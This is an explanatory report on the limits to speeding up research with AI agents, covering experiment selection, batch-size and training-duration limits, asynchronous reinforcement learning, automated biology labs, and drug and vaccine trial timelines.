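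Choosing better experiments can save more time than doing the labour faster. If one idea in ten works, the team whose cycle lasts 3.4 days with an agent's help will need ten cycles on average, or 34 days, to find a good one. An infinitely fast agent would cut this to 30 days. An agent that worked no faster but chose ideas that succeeded one time in five would cut it to 17 days.

Some evidence suggests that models can help with this choice. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Anthropic, according to its own posts as reproduced by PulseAugur, took research sessions in which a person had made a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Claude Mythos Preview improved on the person's choice 64% of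 the time, compared with 22% for models in 2024. But Anthropic picked sessions in which the person had gone wrong, so the test doesn't show that the model makes better choices in general.

Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much there is to gain from choosing experiments better. One thought competent researchers already choose nearly as well as anyone could, partly because results are too noisy to be a reliable guide to the next step. Another thought a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, in which case an agent that could spot them would help a great deal.

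### Making the run itself faster

Agents can also rewrite an experiment's code so that the same run takes less time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies. In one of its tests, Anthropic gives a new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks.

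In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, according to Audience Intelligence's *The Research Loop*. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

This speedup applies to the run, which stays fixed in Amdahl's law when only the labour gets faster. If the two-day run in the first table were three times as fast, the cycle with the tenfold faster agent would fall from 3.4 days to 2.1. At 52 times the speed, the run would take 55 minutes and the cycle 1.4 days, most of it spent in the queue. If other teams' runs also became faster, they would free their chips sooner and shorten the queue.

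Real research is unlikely to speed up by anywhere near 52 times. The figure depends on how slow the original code was, and a person could evidently make that code four times as fast within a working day. Companies have already put a lot of effort into the code for their large runs. One of Forethought's interviewees said that the use of chips was already highly optimised, especially for the largest experiments. Once a company has removed the waste from its training code, it has to look elsewhere for the next speedup. The result also comes from Anthropic's own test of a model it sells.

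Even so, the test is good evidence that agents can shorten some waits as well as the labour around them. They can probably speed up new experimental code the most, because nobody has had time to optimise it. Until recently, doing so was often not worth the time. If a person spends six hours making an eight-hour run four times as fast, the six hours saved only offset the work, unless somebody repeats the run. An agent that did the same job in half an hour would save five and a half hours on the first run.

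### When small tests mislead

Small experiments are the fastest, but some methods work only on large models. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A team that tried it only on those two could have dropped one of the most useful methods in the field.

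A small test can also badly underestimate a real improvement. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison by Gundlach and colleagues of two language model designs, the older LSTM and the transformer, which nearly all leading models now use. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in training runs of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times as many operations. A third design that was ten times as efficient as the LSTM at every size would have beaten the transformer in the smaller test but lost to it in the larger one.

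Small tests can be worthwhile even if they are wrong fairly often. Suppose two of the team's 20 ideas are good, and the small test misses a good idea a quarter of the time. Testing everything at full size finds both good ideas in 40 days. Screening with small tests finds an average of 1.5 in eight days, or nearly four times as many per day, provided the good ideas that pass are among the three tested at full size. But the missed ideas may be the most valuable ones, because a method whose advantage grows with model size can look unremarkable in a small model.

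Researchers can reduce this risk by testing an idea at several sizes to see whether its advantage grows or shrinks. One interviewee suggested looking for the smallest size that still gives most of the information. Agents could make these tests easy to set up, and might get better at predicting which ideas will work in a large model after seeing many of them. But a prediction about a much larger model can still be wrong, so a company has good reason to try a new method in at least one large run before committing months of computing to it.

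## Why does training a large model take weeks or months?

Training a large model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) cites a figure of 2.788 million chip-hours for DeepSeek's model with 671 billion parameters. A single chip would need 318 years to do that much work, and 2,000 chips would need about 58 days. But 2.8 million chips couldn't finish it in an hour, because training is a long chain of steps, and each one starts from the result of the one before.

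### A chain of updates

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The chips process a batch of text, measure the model's errors and calculate how to update its parameters to reduce those errors. Many chips can share the work on one batch, but the updates have to happen one after another because each update starts from the parameters the previous one produced.

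A larger batch makes each update more accurate. With a small batch, the calculated change depends a lot on which texts the batch happens to contain. Doubling a small batch removes some of this noise, so the model needs about half as many updates. Once the batch is very large, the calculation is almost exact, and adding more text hardly improves it.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described this trade-off with a formula:

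(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

*S* is the number of updates a model needs to reach a given level of performance, and *E* is the number of examples it processes in those updates. *Smin* is the minimum number of updates, however large the batches, and *Emin* is the minimum number of examples, however many updates the model makes. The critical batch size is *Emin*/*Smin*. At that size, training takes twice the minimum number of both updates and examples. With a batch *r* times the critical size, it takes *Smin*(1 + 1/*r*) updates and *Emin*(1 + *r*) examples.

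Suppose *Smin* is 100,000 and each update takes 10 seconds. The developer adds chips in proportion to the batch size, so the time per update stays the same.

| Batch size and number of chips (critical size = 1) | Updates | Length of run | Total compute (critical size = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 1,000,000 | 116 days | 0.56 |
| 1/3 | 400,000 | 46 days | 0.67 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 23 days | 1 |
| 3 | 133,000 | 15 days | 2 |
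| 9 | 111,000 | 13 days | 5 |
| Unlimited | 100,000 | 12 days | Unlimited |

Below the critical batch size, larger batches save a lot of time for little extra compute. Raising the batch from the critical size to nine times that size uses five times as much compute but only shortens the run from about 23 days to about 13.

McCandlish and colleagues found that the formula fitted most of their training runs well. The critical size varied by task, from 20 images for a simple image model to probably more than 10 million observations for an agent that played the video game Dota 2.

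### Newer estimates of the batch limit

*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the formula still fits language models fairly well, except at very small batch sizes. It also found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text and doesn't depend on the size of the model. With four times as much text, the batch can double, but the model still needs twice as many updates. So the chain of updates gets longer as developers train on more text, even if they can buy all the chips they want.

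This gives developers in a hurry a reason to train a smaller model on more text, because each update is faster and the batch can be larger. When Bergsma and colleagues used large batches, a model with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter needed less time and compute than one with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

Developers may also have been using smaller batches than necessary. McCandlish and colleagues had suggested a shortcut that estimates the critical size from how much the calculated changes vary between examples. Merrill, Arora and colleagues tested it in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) on two open language models, OLMo 1B and 7B, and found its estimates several orders of magnitude too low. To measure the critical size directly, they took saved copies of each model from different points in training, continued training them with various batch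 sizes, and looked for the size at which results began to worsen. The critical size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens.

A developer can therefore start with a small batch and enlarge it during the run. Merrill and colleagues doubled the batch twice while training OLMo 1B and got a slightly better model than the original with 43% fewer updates. The reduction was this large partly because the original run used a batch well below the critical size for most of training.

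*Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to save time even when training starts at the critical batch size. Developers normally lower a setting called the learning rate towards the end of a run, which makes the changes to the parameters smaller. Whenever the usual schedule would halve the learning rate, Seesaw divides it by only √2 and doubles the batch size. Models with 150 to 600 million parameters reached the same performance with the same compute in about 36% less time, which is the method's theoretical maximum. That saving would cut the 23-day run to 15 days, provided the developer has enough chips for the larger batches. But Seesaw did worse than the usual schedule when the starting batch was well above the critical size, and the largest model tested was about a thousandth the size of DeepSeek's.

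A better way of calculating each update can also reduce the number of updates needed. Essential AI compared a newer method, Muon, with the standard one, AdamW, on models with up to 4 billion parameters. Muon needed 10% to 15% less text to reach the same performance (*Muon*, 2025), which means 10% to 15% fewer updates at the same batch size. Its advantage held or grew as the batch got larger.

In small runs, the batch size may be able to grow a lot before it reaches the limit. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a training run on 10.4 billion tokens gave almost the same result with a batch of 2 million tokens as with 256,000. The larger batch cut the number of updates from about 40,000 to about 5,000.

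### What limits the speed of each update

The table assumes that every update takes 10 seconds, but a developer could use extra chips to shorten the updates instead of enlarging the batch. Ideally, nine times as many chips working on the same batch would cut each update to 1.1 seconds and the 23-day run to 2.6 days, with no extra arithmetic. In practice, the chips also have to exchange results, which takes a larger share of each update as each chip does less arithmetic.

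*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) works out how far this can go. In the simplest arrangement, several copies of the model each process part of the batch and then add up their results. To add them up, each copy has to receive about two numbers per parameter, however small its part of the batch.

Developers can also divide the model's layers between groups of chips. The layers have to run in order, so the batch passes through them in small pieces, as on an assembly line. The last group waits for the first piece to arrive. With *N* groups and *m* pieces, the chips are idle for (*N* − 1)/(*N* − 1 + *m*) of the time, which is 18% for 8 groups and 32 pieces. Better scheduling can remove this wait. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite a method by Qi and colleagues that fills the gaps with calculations whose results no other group needs yet.

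Once moving data is the bottleneck, adding chips still speeds up training, but by less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect the share of each chip's capacity in use to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Nine times as many chips would then make training four to five times as fast.

Some delay remains no matter how many chips are used. Even a tiny multiplication takes a chip a few microseconds, and so does sending a message to another chip. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each multiplication that has to wait for the one before. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs 400 of these multiplications in a row, so an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. At that speed, the 200,000 updates in the example would take 12 minutes, so this delay is not why training takes weeks today.

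They estimate that in a three-month run, moving data starts to waste much of the chips' capacity above about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, and that delay makes a run of more than about 10³¹ operations impossible. The largest run at the time used 10²⁶ operations, about a hundredth of the first limit. In their formula, this limit is proportional to the square of the run's length. A run of 10²⁶ operations could therefore have finished in about nine days without much waste, if the developer had ten times as many chips as it would need to do the same run in three months.

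Such estimates are rough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say a similar one could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, and even a tenfold error would turn nine days into about one day or three months. They also assumed a batch of 4 million tokens. If large models can use the 17 million that Merrill and colleagues measured, the shortest efficient run would be about a quarter as long. The largest runs of 2024 probably took months because developers had too few chips, not because the updates have to happen one after another.

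### How long developers choose to train

Training for twice as long on the same chips gives twice as much compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates from 38 models that the training time of leading language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects the trend to reach 8.6 months around May 2027. That growth rate implies a little over four months in May 2025 and about seven months in October 2026. Individual runs can be much shorter or longer.

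Epoch AI thinks it makes little sense to train for more than about nine months. Its report *The Longest Training Run* models a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. Starting later leaves less time for training but allows the developer to use better chips. If the work done per dollar grows at a continuous rate *g* per year, the best length is 1/*g* years. With a longer run, the developer could get more total work done by starting slightly later.

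Epoch AI originally estimated the best length of a training run at 3.55 years, counting only better chips as progress. Its newer estimate also counts better algorithms, which it thinks make compute three times as effective each year, while chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year. The combined rate *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

According to this formula, agents could lead developers to choose shorter runs without making training itself faster. If agents doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that compute became nine times as effective each year instead of three, the best run length would fall to 4.8 months. A developer who started a nine-month run would finish it using badly outdated methods.

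It is less clear that developers choose a run's length this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that past runs were shorter than nearly all of the model's upper limits, but that the data did not support the model's account of how developers choose. According to a remark on the same page, a limit of about a year should still roughly hold. Epoch AI notes in *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* that competition is another reason to keep runs short, because companies want to release new products often.

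### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

The text for pre-training exists before the run starts, but in reinforcement learning the model has to produce its own training data by attempting tasks. The developer's software then scores the attempts. In the simplest version, the latest model must finish a batch of attempts before each update.

If one attempt takes six hours, a strictly serial run can make four updates a day, or 120 in 30 days, even if the updates take no time. With five-minute attempts, it could make 8,640. With six-hour attempts, a thousand times as many chips could run a thousand times as many attempts before each update, but the run would still make only 120 updates in 30 days. At that rate, a skill that takes at least 500 updates to learn would need at least 125 days.

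Large batches may be especially useful here. McCandlish and colleagues expected the critical batch size to be larger for tasks that are long or rarely give a reward, because a single attempt at such a task gives little information about what to change. A developer might therefore learn a lot from 120 updates if each uses thousands of attempts.

Each batch also has to wait for its slowest attempt. If nine attempts in ten take two hours and the rest take six, a batch of 64 will almost always take six hours. The average attempt takes only 2.4 hours, so the chips running the attempts would be idle 60% of the time.

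Asynchronous training avoids this wait. One group of chips keeps running attempts while another updates the model with those that have finished. With an update every half hour, the developer can make 1,440 updates in 30 days instead of 120. To base each update on as many attempts as before, the developer would need to run 12 times as many at once. If the number running at once stayed the same, each update would use about a twelfth as many attempts, or somewhat more because the chips would spend less time idle.

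The drawback is that the data are out of date, because the model goes through 12 updates during a six-hour attempt. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes this lag from the lag that builds up while a finished attempt waits for the trainer to use it. Old attempts show what an earlier version of the model did, so they are a poorer guide to how the current version should change. Training becomes less efficient as the lag grows, according to *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026), and *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that it can also become unstable late in a run.

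*GAC* (2026) measured how much old data harms the training of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. After training without lag, the model averaged 53.8% on seven reasoning benchmarks. With a lag of 16 updates, models trained with existing methods for handling old data scored 4 to 5 points lower, but one trained with the paper's own correction scored 53.7%. At a lag of 32, training without a correction collapsed. If attempts took six hours and the trainer made an update every 11 minutes, the lag would reach 32. These were reasoning problems, so old data could do more or less harm on tasks that take hours.

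Another approach, called evolution strategies, makes small random changes to the model, tests each variant and moves the parameters towards the variants that did best. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (Hoy, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and found that accuracy fell only slightly even when all the test results were out of date. However, the method needs many tests.

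### Which limits agents could relax

Agents could write code that leaves chips idle less often. In Essential AI's runs, the chips did close to half the arithmetic they were theoretically capable of, so perfect code could have made those runs at most about twice as fast with the same method and chips. This is much less than the 52-fold speedup in Anthropic's test on a small model.

Better algorithms could save more time, because they can reduce the number of updates. Batch schedules, Muon and corrections for old data are all software, so agents could try to improve them. In reinforcement learning, agents could also speed up the tools each attempt uses. If they cut a six-hour attempt to three hours, even a strictly serial run could make 240 updates in 30 days. They can't cut it that far if most of the six hours goes to an experiment that can't be shortened.

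The delay within each update depends mostly on hardware. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better connections between chips could allow runs up to a hundred times larger in the same three months. By their formula, that would also let a run of a given size finish in as little as a tenth of the time. Agents could help design such hardware, but somebody would still have to manufacture and power it. To go further, developers would need larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers, so that less of the work has to happen in order. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that both may be hard to achieve.

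## How fast could laboratory biology and drug trials go?

Cell growth is serial, like the updates in a training run, because each generation comes from the one before. The bacterium *E. coli* can double about every 20 minutes, while human cells in a dish need roughly a day. Growing either a thousandfold takes ten doublings, or a little over three hours for the bacteria and about ten days for the human cells. A mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks and the pups need around seven more to mature, so breeding three generations of mice takes about seven months.

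A different method sometimes shortens these times, but a robot that handles dishes faster doesn't. Researchers used to produce a mouse with several altered genes by altering one gene at a time and crossing the animals over several generations. The gene-editing tool CRISPR lets them alter several genes in a single embryo.

### What an automated laboratory speeds up

OpenAI connected its model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, and had it look for a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis. This technique makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents and chemicals, without living cells. In each round GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, and robots prepared them, incubated them and measured how much protein each one made. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next batch.

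Smith, Wong and colleagues report six rounds of testing in six months in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The last three rounds took two months. The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures, and the best one made protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 of the best published recipe.

The mixtures usually incubated for 20 hours, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. Six incubations of 20 hours add up to five days out of six months. Even the last three rounds took about 20 days each, including roughly one day of incubation. Smith and colleagues don't say what took up the rest of the time, but the final round alone sent 128 plates, each holding dozens of mixtures, through shared instruments. People also bought chemicals that GPT-5 had specified, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and improved the DNA and the cell extract between rounds. If everything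 except incubation took one day per round, six rounds would take 11 days.

So the chemistry would have allowed much shorter rounds than the laboratory achieved. The robots increased the number of mixtures per round, which is valuable when a recipe has many ingredients that affect each other.

It is hard to tell how much GPT-5's choices contributed. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, just after the model received internet access, data analysis tools and the published record-holding recipe, and people improved the DNA and the cell extract. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the result covers one protein and one system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, it produced only six in amounts large enough to see on a standard test.

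Another laboratory run by language models took three rounds to improve an enzyme used for reading DNA, according to *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering*. The new enzyme led to 37% fewer reading errors than a commercial one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions that laboratories like these work within a narrow range of equipment and tasks, and are still far from being a general scientist that needs no supervision.

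### How much faster could a research project go?

Hebenstreit and colleagues collected 20 reported speedups from 16 publications for their 2025 review of the limits to biomedical research. They concluded that current general-purpose AI could make both mental and laboratory work about twice as fast, and that much more advanced systems might make mental work 100 times as fast and laboratory work 25 times as fast. In these estimates, biological processes that can't be sped up still take as long as they do now.

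Current AI would cut the review's 36-month example project to 19.5 months. The most advanced AI would make the project ten times faster, but it would not shorten the three of the 12 laboratory months that are biological waiting. Those three months would make up 83% of the shortened project, up from 8% of the original.

The tenfold speedup depends heavily on how long that wait is. If six of the 12 laboratory months were fixed, the fastest project would take 6.5 months, a speedup of 5.6. If nine were fixed, it would take 9.4 months, a speedup of 3.8.

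The 25-fold figure for laboratory work is also doubtful, because some of the evidence behind it measures throughput. In one study, a robotic system handled 16 samples at a time and ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days. A person would need about half a day for each, so the review counts this as a 40-fold speedup. A chemist who has to see one result before choosing the next experiment would gain far less. Hebenstreit and colleagues point out the difference between speed and throughput, but their example still divides laboratory time by 25.

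Delays outside the laboratory can also cancel most of the speedup. One AI-guided protein project in the review took six months, including shipping delays, compared with six to 12 months by ordinary methods. Its researchers thought better planning could have cut the time to two months, and continuous operation could have cut it to one or two weeks.

Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted eight researchers who had led projects lasting six years on average. Seven of the eight thought the most optimistic figure for running experiments was too high, and all seven who answered about designing experiments thought the most optimistic figure for that was too high as well. One said that taking blood from 200 people takes a set amount of time. Another had measured an effect three months after treatment. Researchers may underestimate how well future AI will design experiments, but measuring an effect three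 months after treatment will still require a three-month wait.

### How long a drug takes

Drug development adds years of waiting for patients. After laboratory and animal tests, Phase 1 trials check a drug's safety in a small group. Phase 2 looks for signs that it works and for the right dose, and Phase 3 tests it on a larger group, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a study for the US government, estimated the average length of each stage. The table shows these estimates and what happens in each stage.

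| Stage | Months | Labour | Recruitment | Follow-up | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | 31.2 | Choosing a target, designing and making molecules | None | Watching animals for harm | FDA permission to begin trials |
| Phase 1 | 27.8 | Planning, running clinics, analysis | 51 people per trial | Side effects at each dose | Ethics board |
| Phase 2 | 34.0 | The same | 235 people per trial | First signs of benefit | Ethics board |
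| Phase 3 | 38.0 | The same | 630 people per trial | Benefits and harms, often for a year or more | Ethics board |
| FDA review | 16.2 | Answering the FDA's questions | None | Any trials still running | The FDA's decision |

The stages add up to 147 months, but companies often start one phase before the previous one ends. Allowing for this overlap, Sertkaya and Berger's figures imply about 117 months, or nearly ten years. If agents did everything before the human trials instantly, the total would fall to 86 months, a speedup of 1.36 times.

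Newer figures for human trials are longer. The median time from the first human test to approval reached ten years in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials and sells data about them. In Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), IQVIA executive Brian O'Dwyer puts the 2024 figure at 8.9 years. He also reports that recruiting patients for a trial took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9.

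For some of the ten years, no trial is running. Drug Store News reported from IQVIA's 2025 edition that the gaps between trials typically added up to 17 months per drug, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that they had since grown by three months. O'Dwyer blames late decisions and teams that aren't ready for the next trial. He thinks AI may help more by closing these gaps than by speeding up individual tasks. His company sells such services, but his reasoning is sound, since agents could do most of the work of preparing the next trial while the current one is still running. Removing all 20 months would cut the ten years to just over eight, making the process 1.2 times as fast.

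So far, AI seems to have improved drugs' chances of success more than it has sped up their development. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled drugs at small companies succeeded in Phase 1, a much higher rate than for comparable drugs developed without AI. In Phase 2, the two groups had similar success rates. The sample was small, and IQVIA found no effect on overall development time.

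Raising success rates would still help a great deal, though each medicine would take as long to develop as before. Sertkaya and Berger estimate that only 8.5% of candidates that enter laboratory and animal testing reach the market, and that the Phase 1 success rate is 60%. Raising the Phase 1 rate to 75%, with the other rates unchanged, would bring 10.6% to market, so the same number of candidates would yield a quarter more medicines.

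### The timeline of an AI-designed drug

Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI both to choose the target of its drug rentosertib and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. The company had a finished drug candidate in February 2021, 18 months after the project began, according to its *Preliminary Phase 2a readout for a novel drug discovered and designed*. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that after this point "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

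The table shows the drug's history and the company's plans. The last column is a guess at how fast the same project could have gone with very capable agents, twice as many clinics in Phase 3, and no change to the treatment periods.

| Stage | Dates | Months | Months in a faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| From target to drug candidate | August 2019 to February 2021 | 18 | 6 |
| Animal tests and first human trials | to June 2023 | 28 | 20 |
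| Phase 2a trial | to August 2024 | 14 | 9 |
| Interval before Phase 3 | to September 2026 | 25 | 3 |
| Phase 3 recruitment | to November 2028 | 26 | 13 |
| Last patients' treatment, then analysis | to December 2029 | 13 | 12.5 |
| Preparing the application | to March 2030 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Review | to September 2030 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | | 133 | 70 |

Proffitt gives September 2025 as the date for the first Phase 3 patient, but Insilico announced the trial only in July 2026, so the table uses an assumed date of September 2026.

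Designing rentosertib with AI shortened the whole project only a little. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* says the industry usually needs two and a half to four years to reach a drug candidate. At that pace, the project would have taken 145 to 163 months instead of 133, so AI made it 1.09 to 1.23 times as fast. Even if this stage usually takes the five to six years that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, AI made the project only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast.

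The faster version is 1.9 times as fast as the real one, with most of the time saved in recruitment and the interval before Phase 3. Insilico was also running a second Phase 2a trial in the United States during that interval, but 25 months between trials is a long time for patients who typically live two to four years after diagnosis.

Phase 3 will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks each, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). The company expects to need about 50 clinics, so each needs to recruit only about one patient every four months. More than three million people have the disease, which suggests that recruitment depends more on the number of clinics and of willing, eligible patients than on how many people are ill. Agents could search medical records for candidates and handle the paperwork to open new clinics, but clinic staff would still have to examine the patients and win their trust.

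### More participants or more time

Once patients have enrolled, the length of a trial depends on how soon the drug's effect shows. For a vaccine, researchers compare the number of people who fall ill in the vaccinated group and in the placebo group. They need enough cases to rule out chance, and the time this takes is roughly

months = cases needed / (people on placebo × monthly risk of illness)

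With 15,000 people on placebo and a monthly risk of 0.5%, 75 fall ill each month, so reaching 150 cases takes two months. With 30,000 people on placebo, it takes one month. If the vaccine needs two doses four weeks apart and another two weeks to take effect, the trial takes six weeks longer, because cases don't count until then.

| People on placebo | Time to collect 150 cases | With the six-week wait |
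|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 4 months | 5.5 months |
| 15,000 | 2 months | 3.5 months |
| 30,000 | 1 month | 2.5 months |
| 60,000 | 2 weeks | 2 months |

In the table, everyone joins on the same day. Suppose the clinics can enrol only 5,000 people a month into the placebo group. Not counting the six-week wait, a trial that stops enrolling at 15,000 will reach 150 cases after three and a half months. Raising the target to 30,000 would save only about one day, because the trial would have its 150 cases before most of the extra people had joined. The researchers would need more clinics to finish much sooner.

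A one-month vaccine trial cannot show whether protection lasts a year, however many people take part. A larger trial can detect rarer side effects. If none of 15,000 vaccinated people has a particular side effect, its true rate is probably below 1 in 5,000, and with 30,000 people the limit falls to 1 in 10,000. But a one-month trial of any size will miss a side effect that takes a year to appear.

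A more effective drug can shorten a trial considerably. When researchers measure an average improvement, such as a change in lung capacity, the number of patients they need is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well can be tested on a quarter as many. At the pace Insilico plans for rentosertib, recruiting 80 patients instead of 320 would take six and a half months instead of 26. An agent that designed a drug twice as effective would therefore bring the result forward by more than a year and a half, even if the design took just as long. Regulators may still want more than 80 patients, to look for side effects.

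### What companies overlapped in 2020

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine trial was about the size of the 15,000-person example, with some 30,000 participants, half of them on placebo. Scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March and began Phase 3 on 27 July, while still following people from its earlier trials. Infections in the United States rose steeply that autumn, so cases arrived quickly. The company reported 95 cases on 16 November and 196 two weeks later. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December, a week after Pfizer and BioNTech's.

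That took 11 months from the sequence to authorisation, whereas new vaccines have often taken around ten years. The 11 months don't include the years researchers had already spent on related coronaviruses and on the mRNA technology that both vaccines use.

Companies saved much of the time by doing steps in parallel. Normally a company waits for one phase to succeed before it pays for the next, and it doesn't make large stocks of a product that may fail. In 2020 the trials overlapped, factories started production before the results were in, and the FDA reviewed data as they arrived.

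This put a lot of money at risk. The US government committed more than $10 billion to vaccines that year, including $1.5 billion in August for 100 million doses of Moderna's, months before anyone knew whether it worked. Pfizer turned down US development funding and risked about $2 billion of its own. Some vaccines failed. Merck abandoned both of its candidates in January 2021, and CureVac's vaccine was only 48% effective.

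The companies still ran the trials that show whether a vaccine is safe and works. They tested the vaccines in animals, though partly at the same time as in people, and gave them to small groups before large ones. The FDA required two months of follow-up after the last dose for at least half of the Phase 3 participants. In December 2020, nobody knew how long protection would last. It weakened within months, and booster campaigns began in 2021.

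Overlapping phases is harder to justify for an ordinary drug. Sertkaya and Berger put the average cost of Phase 3 at $89 million and the chance of success in Phase 2 at 36%. By the earlier rule for acting on a guess, the time saved must be worth more than $159 million to justify starting Phase 3 before the Phase 2 results arrive. A successful drug might well earn that much. But nearly two times in three, the drug would fail Phase 2 while the company was already giving it to hundreds of patients in Phase 3. The company would also have to choose the Phase 3 dose without the Phase 2 results, which are supposed to determine it.

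Recruitment also went much faster during the pandemic. The UK's RECOVERY trial of treatments for COVID-19 took nine days to set up and enrolled 10,000 patients in two months, according to Xtalks' *World Clinical Trials Day 2026 Looks at the Science, Setbacks and Systems* (2026). Insilico plans to enrol about 12 patients a month. RECOVERY could recruit from hospitals full of suitable patients, and it mainly had to record whether they were alive 28 days later. A trial in a chronic lung disease has neither advantage, though it could probably copy some of RECOVERY's simple paperwork.

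### Measuring something sooner

Researchers can also shorten follow-up by measuring a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or the amount of virus in the blood, instead of the outcome patients care about. This works especially well for HIV drugs, because a drug that keeps the virus at very low levels also prevents AIDS. Researchers can therefore judge a new HIV drug in months, without waiting for people to become ill.

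A surrogate can also be badly wrong. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent sudden deaths. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the irregular beats but killed people in another way. When a large trial compared them with placebo, patients taking them died more than twice as often.

Rentosertib's 12-week trial measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 on placebo. The result is encouraging, but the two groups had only 18 and 17 patients, and nobody knows yet whether the improvement lasts or helps people live longer.

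If regulators accepted a 12-week result in Phase 3 as well, the trial would end about nine months sooner. The whole project would still take 124 months, down from 133, because recruitment would take as long as before. Surrogates save much more time when the real outcome takes many years, as with drugs that prevent heart disease or dementia. But checking whether a surrogate can be trusted also takes longest in those cases, because someone has to follow patients until the real outcome appears. Researchers can then use the result for every later drug that works in a similar way.

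Simulation could replace some experiments. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins that researchers might otherwise spend months or years working out in the laboratory. Hebenstreit and colleagues left such replacements out of their estimates because the effect is hard to predict, so the estimates could be too low. Simulating a whole patient is much harder. Even predicting how a single cell behaves requires experiments that measure how it responds to a great many changes.

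A simulator can be useful even if it isn't good enough to replace a trial. Suppose a simulator passes 80% of the drugs that would succeed in Phase 2 and 30% of those that would fail. If 36% of all candidates would succeed, about 60% of those that pass would. A company that tested only those drugs would run far fewer failed trials, but it would lose a fifth of its good drugs, and each remaining trial would take as long as it does now.

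### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes a forecast for biology that assumes AI systems more capable than Nobel prizewinners in most fields. He argues that much of biology's progress comes from a few discoveries, such as CRISPR, that many of these could have been made years earlier, and that more and better researchers would make them sooner. He also argues that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, and cites the COVID-19 vaccines as proof that a very effective product can get through trials quickly.

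Both arguments have merit. Capable agents could plausibly increase the number of promising discoveries tenfold, because laboratories can pursue them in parallel. A better drug can also be tested in a much smaller trial.

The main objection is that later treatments build on what doctors learn from earlier ones. If a drug takes two and a half years to design and test in animals and then ten years to reach approval, a century allows eight successive generations of drugs. To fit eight generations into a decade, each would have to take 15 months. Rentosertib's Phase 3 treatment period alone lasts 12 months. Researchers can often start on a successor after a strong Phase 2 result, without waiting for approval. Even so, a tenfold speedup along such a chain would require nearly every drug to show its full effect within a few months.

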